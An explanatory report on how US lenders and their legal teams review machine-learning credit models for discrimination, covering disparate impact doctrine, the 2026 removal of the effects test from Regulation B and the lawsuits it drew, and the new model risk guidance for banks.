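# How legal and compliance teams approve machine-learning models for discrimination risk, and what counts as evidence that bias has been addressed

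## What does a fairness review examine, and under which laws?

A fairness review checks a model for unlawful discrimination before a company uses it to make decisions about people, and again while it is in use. Reviewers examine the model's inputs, how its decisions affect legally protected groups, and whether a different model would do the same job with less harm to those groups. Banks, insurers and employers all use such models, but American lenders, who call this work fair lending testing, have the most practice in reviewing them. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) describes lenders' programs as decades old and probably the longest-running example of algorithmic fairness work.

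### One loan application

Most lenders keep their credit models secret, but Upstart, an American online lending platform, is a partial exception. In December 2020 it agreed with two advocacy groups, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center, to let the law firm Relman Colfax monitor its model and publish the findings. Relman Colfax's second report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2021), traces an application from start to finish.

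The applicant fills in a web form with their name, birth date and address, and the purpose and amount of the loan. Upstart uses these to fetch a credit report, then checks the applicant against the minimum requirements of the banks that lend through its platform, such as a minimum credit score or no recent bankruptcy. Applicants who meet no bank's requirements get no offer and never reach the model. For everyone else, a machine-learning model combines the credit report with the applicant's own answers and other data, including some on higher education, to predict the probability that the borrower will default and the probability that they will repay early. A pricing engine converts these predictions into an annual percentage rate, the yearly cost of the loan. Upstart then compares that rate with the maximum that each eligible bank allows. The applicant sees an offer if the rate is within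 at least one bank's limit; otherwise, Upstart declines the application.

The cut-off in this design is therefore a maximum interest rate. In an invented example, the model estimates one applicant's default risk at 10 percent and another's at 13 percent, the pricing engine sets their rates at 33 and 38 percent, and no bank lends above 36 percent. The first applicant gets an expensive loan and the second gets nothing. A reviewer has to examine rates as well as refusals, because both depend on the same prediction. Testing only the model also misses applicants rejected under the banks' own criteria and people who never applied because the advertising did not reach them.

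Lenders usually judge such a model's accuracy by one of two statistics. AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter; 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. (The letters stand for "area under the curve", the curve being a plot of the share of defaulters the model catches against the share of good borrowers it wrongly flags, at every possible cut-off.) The KS statistic, short for Kolmogorov–Smirnov, is the widest gap between defaulters and non-defaulters at any single cut-off:

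KS = max over t of |F_D(t) − F_N(t)|

F_D(t) is the share of defaulters with a predicted risk of t or less, and F_N(t) is the same share among non-defaulters. If 30 percent of defaulters and 75 percent of non-defaulters fall below the cut-off that best separates the two groups, KS is 0.45. Neither formula includes race or sex, so a lender can have an excellent AUC without knowing how its refusal rates differ by race or sex.

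### What the rejected applicant learns

A declined applicant is entitled to an explanation under Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes to implement the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act. CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* requires the lender to notify the applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. A refusal must include the specific principal reasons or notice of the right to request them. A statement that the applicant "failed to achieve a qualifying score" is not enough.

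The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to be factors that the model actually scored. A factor such as the age of a car must be given even if an applicant would not see what it has to do with repayment. Listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender need not explain how a factor counted, so the letter may just say "length of residence". One acceptable way to choose the reasons is to list the factors on which the applicant fell furthest short of people who only just passed.

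These adverse action letters are meant partly to protect applicants against discrimination, according to *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA*, an article in the Federal Reserve publication Consumer Compliance Outlook. They give only limited help because each letter covers only one applicant's factors. Finding out whether a model refuses one group more often than another takes records on thousands of applicants, which the lender holds.

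### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

American law recognizes two forms of discrimination, and a review tests for them separately.

Disparate treatment means deciding about a person differently because of a protected characteristic (a trait such as race, sex, age or national origin). A credit model that used the applicant's sex as an input would be a clear example. Relman Colfax's initial report on Upstart (2021) explains that a policy that explicitly differentiates by a protected characteristic counts as disparate treatment even if the company adopted it with good intentions, so a lender that scored sex in order to approve more women would also be engaging in it. A business reason does not necessarily justify the practice either. The prohibition also covers close proxies, which are variables whose predictive value comes solely or largely from their link to a protected characteristic.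 The report's example is an applicant's immediate neighborhood, which in a segregated city may predict little beyond race. There are narrow exceptions, chiefly for age. Under CFPB's *Comment for 1002.6*, a statistically sound scoring system may use age if it treats applicants aged 62 and over at least as favorably as younger ones.

Disparate impact occurs when a neutral practice falls harder on a protected group, even unintentionally, and the company cannot justify the practice or could replace it with a less harmful one. In the lending dispute that led to the Upstart monitorship, Upstart's model had grouped colleges by the average admission-test scores of their incoming students. The rule was the same for every applicant, but the advocacy groups feared that it would count against graduates of historically Black colleges, whatever their own record of paying bills. Before the monitoring began,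 Upstart switched to grouping colleges by their graduates' incomes, with an adjustment intended to put minority-serving institutions on average level with the rest.

A model that uses no suspect variable can still refuse far more Black applicants than white ones, and a model that uses race as an input can still approve both groups at equal rates.

### The three steps of a disparate impact claim

A gap between groups is not in itself unlawful. Courts assess disparate impact in three steps, and the burden of proof shifts between the parties. A 2013 housing rule from the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), summarized by the law firm Venable (2015), gives the fullest federal statement of those burdens. Relman Colfax's final report on Upstart (2024) applies the same steps to a credit model.

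1. **A disproportionate effect.** The plaintiff must show that the practice disadvantages a protected group to a material degree. Without that showing the claim fails.
2. **A legitimate business need.** The defendant must then prove that the practice is "necessary to achieve one or more substantial, legitimate, nondiscriminatory interests". For a lender, picking out people who are likely to repay is the standard answer. A practice that serves no such need is unlawful, and the inquiry ends there.
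3. **A less discriminatory alternative.** If the defendant succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that another model or practice would serve the same need with a smaller disparity.

There is no plaintiff inside a company, so the reviewers have to work through all three steps themselves. At Upstart, the monitor found that the model approved Black applicants at a materially lower rate than white applicants. It continued to the second step because of this gap, and noted that gaps of this size for at least one group are not unusual in credit models. At the second step, it assumed without investigating that Upstart could show a legitimate need. At the third, it found an alternative model that it thought would probably have been workable and would have narrowed the gap. Upstart and the monitor disagreed about how close an alternative has to come to the original model's accuracy, and they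 never resolved the disagreement.

### The statutes and the two leading cases

Three federal statutes do most of the work.

| Statute | What it covers | Protected characteristics | Authority for disparate impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title VII of the Civil Rights Act (1964) | Employment | Race, color, religion, sex, national origin | Supreme Court, 1971 |
| Fair Housing Act (1968) | Sale, rental and financing of homes | Race, color, religion, sex, disability, familial status, national origin | Supreme Court, 2015 |
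| Equal Credit Opportunity Act (1974) | Any aspect of a credit transaction | Race, color, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age, income from public assistance, exercise of consumer credit rights | Regulation B, until July 2026; no Supreme Court ruling |

Models for mortgages, refinancing, and home equity loans fall under both the housing statute and the credit statute. Models for credit cards or unsecured personal loans normally fall under only the credit statute.

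Disparate impact doctrine began in employment law. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), Black workers at a power company's generating plant challenged a rule that required a high school diploma or a passing score on intelligence tests for hiring or transfer to certain jobs. Neither requirement measured the ability to learn a particular job at the plant. The Court held that Title VII reaches practices that are "fair in form but discriminatory in operation". It made business necessity the test, so an employer could not keep a requirement that shut out Black workers unless it was related to job performance. But in the opinion, which Teaching American History's *Griggs v. Duke Power Company* reproduces in part, the Court also wrote that Title VII does not entitle anyone to a job regardless of qualifications and that it forbids preference for any group, "minority or majority".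 Both principles come up whenever a lender considers changing a model for the sake of one group.

The doctrine entered lending law through the legislative history of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. When Congress extended the Act beyond sex and marital status in 1976, a Senate committee report named *Griggs* as a guide to applying it, particularly on burdens of proof. The Federal Reserve Board, which wrote Regulation B at the time, relied on that history to recognize an "effects test" for credit. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule issued in April, removed the test from the regulation because the statute's text does not mention one.

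Disparate impact claims have a firmer legal basis in housing, because the U.S. Supreme Court confirmed in *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015) that the Fair Housing Act allows them. A Texas nonprofit that helps low-income families find homes had sued the state agency that awards federal housing tax credits to developers, alleging that the agency's choice of sites had entrenched segregation. The Court also made such claims harder to bring. Its opinion, as reprinted by FindLaw, requires "robust causality," meaning that a claim based on a statistical disparity fails unless the plaintiff can point to a policy of the defendant's that causes the disparity. The Court worried that companies would otherwise adopt racial quotas to avoid liability. Morris-Sammons (2025) argues in *Pleading for Housing Justice* that judges have since applied the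 requirement with no regard for the history of segregation, and that it has become a serious obstacle for communities of color.

A credit model should be easier to challenge on this point than a housing agency's judgment, because anyone with the model and the applicant data can change an input, run the model again and see which approvals change. However, outsiders seldom have the model or the data. In January 2026, HUD proposed to withdraw its rule on the burdens of proof and leave the matter to the courts, which would not undo the Supreme Court's decision (HUD, 2026).

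### Complaints and examinations

How a law is enforced affects companies' behavior at least as much as its wording. Title VII relies on workers and job applicants to report suspected discrimination to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which investigates and then either sues or issues a notice that lets the complainant sue. Black and colleagues call this system almost completely reactive. It works when a manager says something revealing, but it suits hiring models badly because rejected candidates can't see other candidates' scores.

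Borrowers can also complain and sue, but banking regulators have the further power to supervise lenders. In a fair lending examination, examiners routinely inspect how a lender prevents discrimination, even when no one has complained or suspects any. They can tell the lender to correct weaknesses and refer the matter for formal enforcement if it does not.

Black and colleagues interviewed 35 lawyers, engineers, regulators and outside specialists, who were clear that regulatory exams mattered more than lawsuits. One bank lawyer said the search for alternative models was mostly meant to avoid "an unpleasant fair lending exam", with lawsuits a lesser concern. Another interviewee saw no regular bias testing in insurance and expected none until someone required it. The interviewees chose to take part and were recruited partly through the researchers' own contacts, so their impressions cannot establish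 how common any practice is. The interviews also predate the 2026 change to Regulation B. Still, every interviewee at a lender covered by these laws described a dedicated fair lending unit, which other studies have not always found at companies the laws don't cover.

According to Black and colleagues, fair lending laws cover institutions that provide credit directly to consumers, but not, for instance, companies that sell credit scores. A bank that buys a score remains responsible for the decisions it makes with it. The law affects the vendor mainly through questions from its customers.

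### A number and a sequence of questions

If a test finds that a model approves Black applicants at 85 percent of the rate for white applicants, that figure helps with the first step of a disparate impact claim. It does not show which part of the model produces the gap, whether that part predicts repayment, or whether another model would predict repayment as well with a smaller gap. Relman Colfax observed in 2021 that many of the fairness measures proposed by researchers do not match the three legal steps at all. Even if the model approved both groups at the same rate, the lender would have a disparate treatment problem if the model achieved this by using race to score applicants.

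## Must an American lender still test for disparate impact?

The answer depends on the type of loan and the state. Mortgage borrowers can still bring disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. For most other consumer credit, the clearest federal authority for such claims was in Regulation B until the CFPB removed it in a rule published on April 22, 2026, and effective July 21. Two lawsuits seek to overturn the rule, and some states apply their own disparate impact standards.

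Neither version of Regulation B requires lenders to test their models. The old version exposed them to liability for unjustified disparities, which gave them a reason to test.

### What the Bureau changed

The old Regulation B referred to the effects test, and its official commentary stated all three steps of a disparate impact claim in one sentence.

The CFPB deleted both passages. The regulation now states that the Act does not provide for an effects test. Under the new commentary, anyone challenging a neutral criterion must show that it functions as a proxy for a protected characteristic and that the lender designed or applied it "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people because of that characteristic.

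Suppose a card issuer's model penalizes applicants who have moved recently. The penalty lowers approvals for Black applicants, and a model without it would predict repayment just as well. A plaintiff could win by proving those facts under the old commentary, but under the new one must also prove that the issuer intended the penalty to disadvantage Black applicants.

About 64,500 people and organizations commented on the proposal, most of them against it, and the CFPB adopted it as proposed. It also turned down requests from supporters. Some asked it to confirm that lenders may keep estimating the demographic makeup of their applicants to check their own compliance. The CFPB replied that the necessary guidance would be too detailed for a regulation, and that it had neither the authority nor the expertise to advise on other laws. Two industry commenters wanted it to state that statistics alone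 cannot establish disparate treatment, but it left that question to the courts. A lender that stops measuring disparities may therefore still face statistics on them from the other side's expert in a disparate treatment case.

### The argument over the statute's wording

The CFPB's argument relies on a test from *Inclusive Communities*, the Supreme Court's 2015 housing decision. The Court wrote that a discrimination law covers disparate impact when its text refers to the consequences of actions as well as the mindset of the actors, and when that reading fits the law's purpose. The CFPB compared the credit statute with provisions that the Court had already interpreted.

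| Provision | Key wording | Does it cover disparate impact? |
|---|---|---|
| Title VII, section 703(a)(2) | "otherwise adversely affect his status as an employee" | Yes (1971) |
| Age Discrimination in Employment Act, section 4(a)(1) | "discriminate … because of such individual's age" | No (2005) |
| Age Discrimination in Employment Act, section 4(a)(2) | Same key phrase as Title VII | Yes (2005, plurality) |
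| Fair Housing Act, section 804(a), on sales and rentals | "otherwise make unavailable" | Yes (2015) |
| Fair Housing Act, section 805(a), on lending | "discriminate … because of race" | Yes (2015) |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act, section 701(a) | "discriminate … on the basis of race" | The Supreme Court has not decided |

Most of the entries in the table support the Bureau's position. When the Court has read a statute to allow disparate impact liability, it has usually relied on a phrase about effects, which the credit statute lacks.

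Like the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the Fair Housing Act's lending provision has no phrase about effects. It covers a similar kind of transaction, yet the Court held that it allows disparate impact claims. The National Community Reinvestment Coalition made this point in its comment on the proposal, adding that the credit law's "on the basis of" suggests impact even more strongly than the housing law's "because of".

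The Bureau answered that the Court had given little explanation for its holding on lending and had relied on *Board of Education v. Harris*, a 1979 case about federal aid to schools. The law in *Harris* withheld money from school districts whose practices resulted in disproportionate dismissals of minority staff, or that "otherwise engaged in discrimination" in hiring and assignments. The Court applied an effects standard to the second clause because it was closely connected to the first. The Bureau reads *Harris* to mean that a ban on discrimination that doesn't mention effects can still cover them if neighboring text does, and it says the credit statute has no such text.

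The housing law's lending section has an exemption for property appraisers who consider factors other than race and the other protected characteristics. An appraiser who takes account of local schools is not acting because of race, so the exemption would be pointless unless effects alone could create liability. The credit statute's exemptions instead let lenders do things that would otherwise be disparate treatment, such as using age in a statistically sound scoring system. The distinction is fair, but the appraiser exemption is weak evidence of what the lending section's original words meant, because Congress added it well after writing that section, as the CFPB concedes in a footnote.

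Opponents also point to the credit statute's provision on punitive damages, which requires courts to consider how far a lender's violation was intentional. That seems to imply that some violations are unintentional. The Bureau replied that the phrase might cover degrees of intent, and that even reckless disregard for the law is a form of intentional behavior. A simpler explanation, which helps neither side much, is that the statute also requires lenders to send notices, and a lender can fail to send one by accident.

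### Fifty years of practice

In the first lawsuit, the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) argues from history that the credit statute allows disparate impact claims. The Federal Reserve Board wrote the effects test into Regulation B in 1977. In 1994, the Justice Department and seven other federal bodies jointly acknowledged that the statute allows such claims. Congress did not pass bills in 1995 and 1997 that would have limited liability to intentional discrimination. The plaintiffs also argue that the *Griggs* opinion used the words "on the basis of" when describing barriers that were discriminatory in operation.

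The Bureau gave this history little weight. The Board had relied entirely on committee reports, which neither house of Congress enacted, and the Supreme Court has never found disparate impact liability based on legislative history alone. Some of the rule's supporters noted that the reports date from 1976, two years after Congress first wrote the ban on discrimination. On the failed bills and later amendments, the Bureau argued that Congress can leave a law unchanged without approving of how courts read it.

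The case law favors disparate-impact liability for lenders, but there is little of it. By the CFPB's count, two federal appeals courts have found that the credit statute covers disparate impact, though the Supreme Court vacated one of those decisions on other grounds. Two more have assumed the point without deciding it. The Bureau found little analysis of the statute's text in any of these decisions. By contrast, when Congress amended the Fair Housing Act, all nine appeals courts that had considered the question had agreed that the Act covered disparate impact, and the Supreme Court cited that agreement as support when it reached the same conclusion in 2015.

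Courts do not have to accept the Bureau's reading, because the Supreme Court held in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means. The outcome is hard to predict because the best argument against the Bureau is a Supreme Court holding that the Court barely explained. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned clients in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) that it was unclear whether courts would agree with the agency.

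### The lawsuits against the rule

Four organizations sued the Bureau in federal court in Washington, D.C., on May 27, 2026. Two of them, the National Fair Housing Alliance and Rise Economy, are nonprofits that promote access to housing and credit. The other two, the statistical consultancy BLDS and the software company SolasAI, sell discrimination testing to lenders. Their lawyers include Relman Colfax, the firm that monitored Upstart.

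They argue that the rule contradicts the statute and that the Bureau adopted it without evidence or a proper analysis of costs. They also object to the process, including a 32-day comment period that ran over Thanksgiving. The National Fair Housing Alliance separately challenges the appointment of Russell Vought, the Bureau's acting director, whom the Senate has never confirmed as director. Federal law allows an acting appointment when the previous director "dies, resigns, or is otherwise unable" to do the job, and the Alliance contends that this does not include a director whom the president fired.

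The plaintiffs could win on procedural grounds or on Vought's appointment without any ruling on disparate impact. The old text of Regulation B would then return, but the Bureau could try again to change it, and the meaning of the statute would remain unsettled.

The fair lending groups that sued the CFPB did not ask for a preliminary injunction, according to Orrick's *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule* (2026), so the Regulation B rule took effect on schedule. Judge Beryl Howell has the case.

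A second suit followed in Massachusetts on October 29, 2026. The plaintiffs are the National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*), represented by the Legal Defense Fund and the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC). Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*, published the same day, described the case as widening an ongoing legal battle. The Bureau would have to win both cases to keep the rule intact.

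### The wider federal withdrawal

The rule carries out a government-wide policy that President Trump set in Executive Order 14281, signed on April 23, 2025. The policy is to eliminate disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". The order binds federal agencies but not courts, states or private plaintiffs.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, removed references to disparate impact from its guidance and deferred upcoming fair lending examinations, according to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). The deferral may matter more to banks than the change in wording, since lenders' staff told Black and colleagues in interviews that they feared examinations more than lawsuits. The Federal Trade Commission joined the withdrawal in August 2026.

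In January 2026, HUD proposed withdrawing its own disparate impact rule. The proposal was not yet final when the NCLC reviewed the law that summer in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026).

### What a lender can still be sued for

Every federal ban on disparate treatment remains in force, including the ban on intentionally using proxies. Reviewers still have to check a model's inputs for variables that stand in for race or sex.

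The Fair Housing Act covers loans secured by a home, such as home equity lines, and, as NCLC points out, loans used to improve or maintain one. If an online lender asks applicants why they are borrowing and lends for home repairs such as a new roof, the Act may therefore cover some of its personal loans but not others, even though the same model scores them all.

Borrowers can still sue for disparate impact under the credit statute, but they must persuade a court that the Bureau has misread it. They generally have five years to sue, compared with two under the Fair Housing Act. An applicant refused a credit card in December 2026 could sue as late as December 2031, almost three years after the current presidential term ends. A future Bureau could restore the old rule before then.

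Lenders may have a defense, because the Act protects a lender that conforms in good faith to an official rule, even if a court later strikes the rule down. One industry commenter wanted the Bureau only to delete the effects test, but the Bureau also stated that the Act contains no such test, which gives lenders something to cite. Plaintiffs could respond that a lender can't conform to a rule that merely declines to prohibit a practice, and a cautious lawyer would not want the defense to depend on winning that argument.

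**State law.** Every state except Mississippi has at least one statute on credit discrimination, though not all of these statutes cover disparate impact. NCLC says California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York have strong laws, and it expects state courts interpreting their own laws to give little weight to the Bureau's reading of the federal Act. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders in writing that credit decisions with a disparate impact may violate state law. In May 2026, Maryland amended its fair housing law to add protection against policies with a discriminatory effect. Massachusetts reached a settlement with the student loan company Earnest over its lending model in 2025.

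New Jersey's Division on Civil Rights adopted a disparate impact regulation in December 2025 under the state's Law Against Discrimination, which covers lending, employment and housing. The Mortgage Bankers Association, a lenders' trade group, has sued over the regulation. In the two federal suits, by contrast, civil rights groups are challenging a federal agency for dropping disparate impact. If the association wins, the state's statute will remain in force, but lenders in New Jersey will have to work out what it covers without the regulation.

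Exposure to disparate impact claims varies by product as follows. Disparate treatment claims are possible for all four.

| Product | Fair Housing Act | Equal Credit Opportunity Act | State law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgage or home equity loan | Yes; the Supreme Court has confirmed it | Only if a court rejects the Bureau's reading | State fair housing and credit laws, where they cover disparate impact |
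| Credit card | Normally no | Same | State credit or civil rights laws, where they cover disparate impact |
| Car loan | Normally no | Same for banks and finance companies; most car dealers come under a separate Federal Reserve regulation, which the Bureau's rule did not change | Same as for cards |
| Small business loan | Only if a home secures the loan or the money goes into residential property | Only if a court rejects the Bureau's reading; the Act covers business credit | Depends on whether the state's law reaches business credit |

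### Have lenders cut back?

The most direct evidence comes from two of the plaintiffs, BLDS and SolasAI, which both allege that clients have reduced spending on their services. SolasAI also alleges that other companies paused contract talks in anticipation of the rule and that it had to delay raising capital for its disparate impact product. The National Fair Housing Alliance complaint gives no figures and names no clients, and both companies need to show that the rule has harmed them in order to sue. Both made these allegations before the rule took effect. A lender that spends less on consultants may have stopped testing or moved the work in-house.

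Comments on the proposal, however, suggest that lenders would keep testing, although they show only what commenters expected. One anonymous commenter told the Bureau that the change was unlikely to have any material effect on how banks organize their fair lending programs, because states and private plaintiffs could still bring claims. A credit union trade association said it would welcome the added flexibility but did not say its members would stop testing. The Innovation Council, whose members include Upstart, Block and Chime, described disparate impact as part of a "pro-innovation framework for preventing discrimination". Companies that sell new kinds of credit models can use disparate impact testing to show regulators and partner banks that those models widen access.

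Lawyers could reasonably advise a lender either to keep testing or to stop. Winthrop & Weinstine told banks in *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation B* (2026) that the rule could reduce their compliance and litigation risk. That is plausible for a card issuer operating mainly in states without a disparate impact standard, because federal examiners are less likely to ask for the tests, and a file showing a large disparity that the lender left alone would help a future plaintiff. Correcting the disparity may also be risky, since the Bureau now associates such corrections with racial balancing. The Consumer Bankers Association and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce raised the concern that the rule could discourage voluntary corrections for this reason.

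Cooley advised lenders to review their programs but noted that state law and the Fair Housing Act may still impose disparate impact liability. That advice gives a national mortgage lender little reason to stop testing. A lender with several products could test only its mortgages, or only its loans in certain states, but it would then need separate procedures for what may be a single model. It would also have no test results for its other loans if a court restored the old rule.

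## Who reviews a model, and who decides whether it is used?

A lender's fair lending team reviews the model, but a business executive usually decides whether to use it. The team can test a model, propose a fairer one and warn of the legal risk, but it generally cannot block a release.

Regulators keep their examinations of lenders confidential, so most of what outsiders know about who reviews and approves models comes from interviews by Black and colleagues. They describe their study as the first empirical account of how lenders test for discrimination.

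### The interview study

The researchers contacted more than 100 practitioners and interviewed 35 people from dozens of organizations. By main role, 11 were engineers, 10 worked for vendors or other third parties, 7 were lawyers and 7 were regulators. Each interview lasted up to an hour. Engineers answered questions about techniques and metrics, while lawyers explained how disparate impact doctrine shaped testing at their companies. One researcher sorted each transcript by theme, and a second checked the result.

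The sample included nobody from smaller lenders or state regulators. The researchers acknowledge that participants may have left things out because of legal caution and a wish to make a good impression. Business executives were not one of the four groups, so the account of their decisions comes largely from people who advise them or build their models.

Because the interviews predate the 2026 change to Regulation B, they describe lenders that still faced a federal rule on disparate impact.

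### From inventory to release

A bank normally keeps an inventory of the models it uses or is developing. When a new credit model enters the inventory, staff rate its fair lending risk, mostly by how directly it affects customers. One outside specialist told the researchers that "the closer the model is to the consumer, the higher the fair lending risk". A model that approves applicants or sets their interest rates therefore gets a high rating, while one that forecasts how much cash a branch needs would get a low one.

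The rating determines how much testing follows. At one lawyer's institution, only models in the highest category get a full disparate impact analysis. Another lawyer's bank often skipped statistical testing, even for models covered by fair lending law, if they used ordinary credit data or the usual questions on an application form. The lawyer said this was partly because the bank was not sure what it would change. That is a poor reason not to test, because ordinary credit data can produce large gaps between groups, and a bank can hardly know what it might change before it sees the results.

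For a high-risk model, reviewers check the input variables for protected characteristics and proxies, then measure how the model's results differ between groups. If their company considers a disparity large enough, they look for a less discriminatory alternative. The fair lending team then gives advice, and the business side chooses a model. If the chosen model still has a disparity, staff often write a memo justifying it.

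Review should continue after release because a disparity can grow even if nobody changes the model. If a lender starts advertising in a new city, for example, the mix of applicants changes, and the approval gap may change with it. Retraining the model on newer data can also change the gap, so a test of the old version is weak evidence about the new one. Black and colleagues report little about how often lenders repeat their discrimination tests.

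Banks call the staff who build and own a model the first line, and the separate staff who check its risks the second line. Discrimination testing has usually belonged to the second line, which is often the only one with access to data on race. The separation protects the reviewers' independence, but one lawyer said it took a lot of time to explain a model to another team well enough for that team to test it. An outside specialist complained that the arrangement requires two complete modeling teams. Some lenders have begun to let designated people in the first line do the testing, though progress is slow.

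### The executive's choice

The researchers' questions for lawyers included whether the fairness team acted as a gate, a guide or a partner. One engineer described a fair lending team that fits the role of guide. The team is "a legal advisor", and company policy lets an executive decide that a fairer model is not worth its cost and accept the legal risk of using the original. Six other interviewees described much the same arrangement.

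The business side compares the cost of the fairer model with the likely cost of a violation and the profit from going ahead. One bank lawyer said, "I don't think we have to make unprofitable decisions." Company policy can allow an executive to reject the fairer model, but that doesn't make the rejection lawful. Where disparate impact law applies, a court could still find that the fairer model would have served the lender's needs.

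The executive is also risking mostly the company's money. The extra profit shows up in the business unit's results within a year or two, but a borrower generally has five years to sue under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and the executive may have changed jobs by the time one does.

### Bargaining over accuracy

The company has to decide whether a fairer model is accurate enough to count as an alternative before anyone can choose it. Model risk staff, who are responsible for the model's performance, want to give up as little accuracy as possible. Fair lending staff will accept a small loss if it narrows the gap between groups appreciably. An outside specialist described the question as a major source of misery. Most lenders had no fixed rule for deciding how much loss was acceptable, and one engineer said the two sides had to "hash it out".

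Another specialist gave an example using the KS statistic, which is higher for more accurate models. The baseline model, which the business proposes to use, has a KS of 0.50. The alternatives score 0.40, 0.48 and 0.49. Some developers would reject all three because none reaches 0.50.

The same specialist thought this unfair, because lenders let models deteriorate by 2.5 or 5 percent before retraining them. A 5 percent drop in KS would take the baseline model to 0.475, which is worse than two of the three alternatives. A 2.5 percent drop would take it to 0.4875, still worse than the best alternative.

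The comparison is inexact. Lenders tolerate some deterioration in a model already in use because retraining is expensive, and a new model that starts at 0.48 may deteriorate further. Even so, a lender that would keep using a model at 0.48 will have trouble arguing that a new one at 0.49 is unworkable.

The choice of statistic also affects the bargaining. Some teams measured the loss in KS, and others in AUC, simple accuracy or forecast dollars. On a loan portfolio worth billions, a drop that looks trivial in AUC can look large in dollars. Several interviewees wanted regulators to say how much loss was acceptable.

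### The new guidance on model risk

Model risk management is a bank's process for validating, approving and monitoring its models. From 2011, American banks built that process around federal guidance known as SR 11-7. On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced SR 11-7 with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve issued as SR 26-2 and the OCC as Bulletin 2026-13.

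The agencies divide validation into three parts:

- **Conceptual soundness:** whether the model's design, assumptions and data make sense.
- **Outcomes analysis:** how the model's predictions compare with what happened, for instance whether borrowers defaulted as often as predicted.
- **Ongoing monitoring:** whether the model still works as products, clients and markets change.

A bank generally validates a model before using it. In urgent cases, it may use the model before validating it, with safeguards such as limits on its use or closer monitoring.

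The agencies also want "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by experts who are independent enough to be objective and have enough influence to get a model changed. Judging by the interviews, many fair lending teams lack that influence.

Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) compares the old and new versions.

| Subject | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
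|---|---|---|
| Banks for which it is most relevant | $1 billion or more in assets | More than $30 billion in assets |
| Definition of a model | Included methods based on mathematical theories | Requires complexity; leaves out simple arithmetic and rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it |
| Independence of validators | Detailed treatment of reporting lines, pay and authority to challenge developers | The rigor of the review matters more than the organization chart |
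| Board and senior management | Detailed duties | General principles, such as clear roles and accountability |

Smaller banks may still need the guidance if they rely heavily on complex models. The new position on independence should make it easier for banks to let first-line staff test their own models, although the agencies were not writing about discrimination tests.

Banks are supposed to validate models they buy as well as those they build, even when the vendor withholds its code, data or methods. A bank reviewing such a model for fairness can use the vendor's scores to measure the approval gap between groups, but it can't rebuild the model to look for a fairer version.

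The guidance does not bind banks. The agencies say they will not criticize a bank for departing from it, but in a footnote they reserve the power to act against violations of law or unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk. A bank therefore can't defend a discriminatory model by showing that it followed the guidance.

### No mention of discrimination

SR 26-2 never mentions discrimination or fair lending. It defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences" associated with models. That would include a bank's losses from a discrimination lawsuit or settlement, but not the harm to a rejected applicant, so a credit model can pass validation without anyone checking its effects by race or sex.

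The risk ratings can also differ. Under SR 26-2, a model's importance depends on its purpose and on how much of the bank's business relies on it. Suppose a large bank tests a new model on $20 million of personal loans. Its model risk staff might rate the model as minor because little money is at stake, but the fair lending team should rate it as high-risk because the bank uses it to decide who gets a loan. If the bank used only the model risk rating, it would give the model too little fair lending review.

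Under the narrower definition of a model, simple rules may also no longer count as models and could drop out of the inventory, even though they can cause disparities just as models can. For example, Upstart's partner banks turned away applicants who failed fixed requirements, such as having no recent bankruptcy, before the credit model scored them. Orrick suggests that banks reassess their inventories against the new definition.

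The OCC also withdrew its 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models, which had an appendix on safety and compliance issues. *Model Risk Management* (2026), an OCC bulletin, replaces that guidance and a handbook booklet for examiners with the new general text. Fair lending law still applies to credit scoring, but the new text has no section on applying it to scoring models.

### Generative AI in credit decisions

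SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which can carry out tasks by itself. The agencies consider both too new and fast-changing to include. SR 26-2 still covers conventional machine-learning credit models.

The OCC partly filled the gap on November 4, 2026, with *Super Intelligence*, a framework for examiners that covers credit decisions among other uses. The title is the Trump administration's new name for artificial intelligence. The OCC (2026) suggests that banks classify a system by what could happen if it fails, how independently it acts and how closely people oversee it, rather than by its technical sophistication. Fair lending staff already take a similar approach when they rate a model by how close it is to the consumer.

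Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) says the framework creates no new requirements for banks and leaves their legal obligations unchanged. The framework's compliance section warns that AI may make it harder to explain a result or detect a violation.

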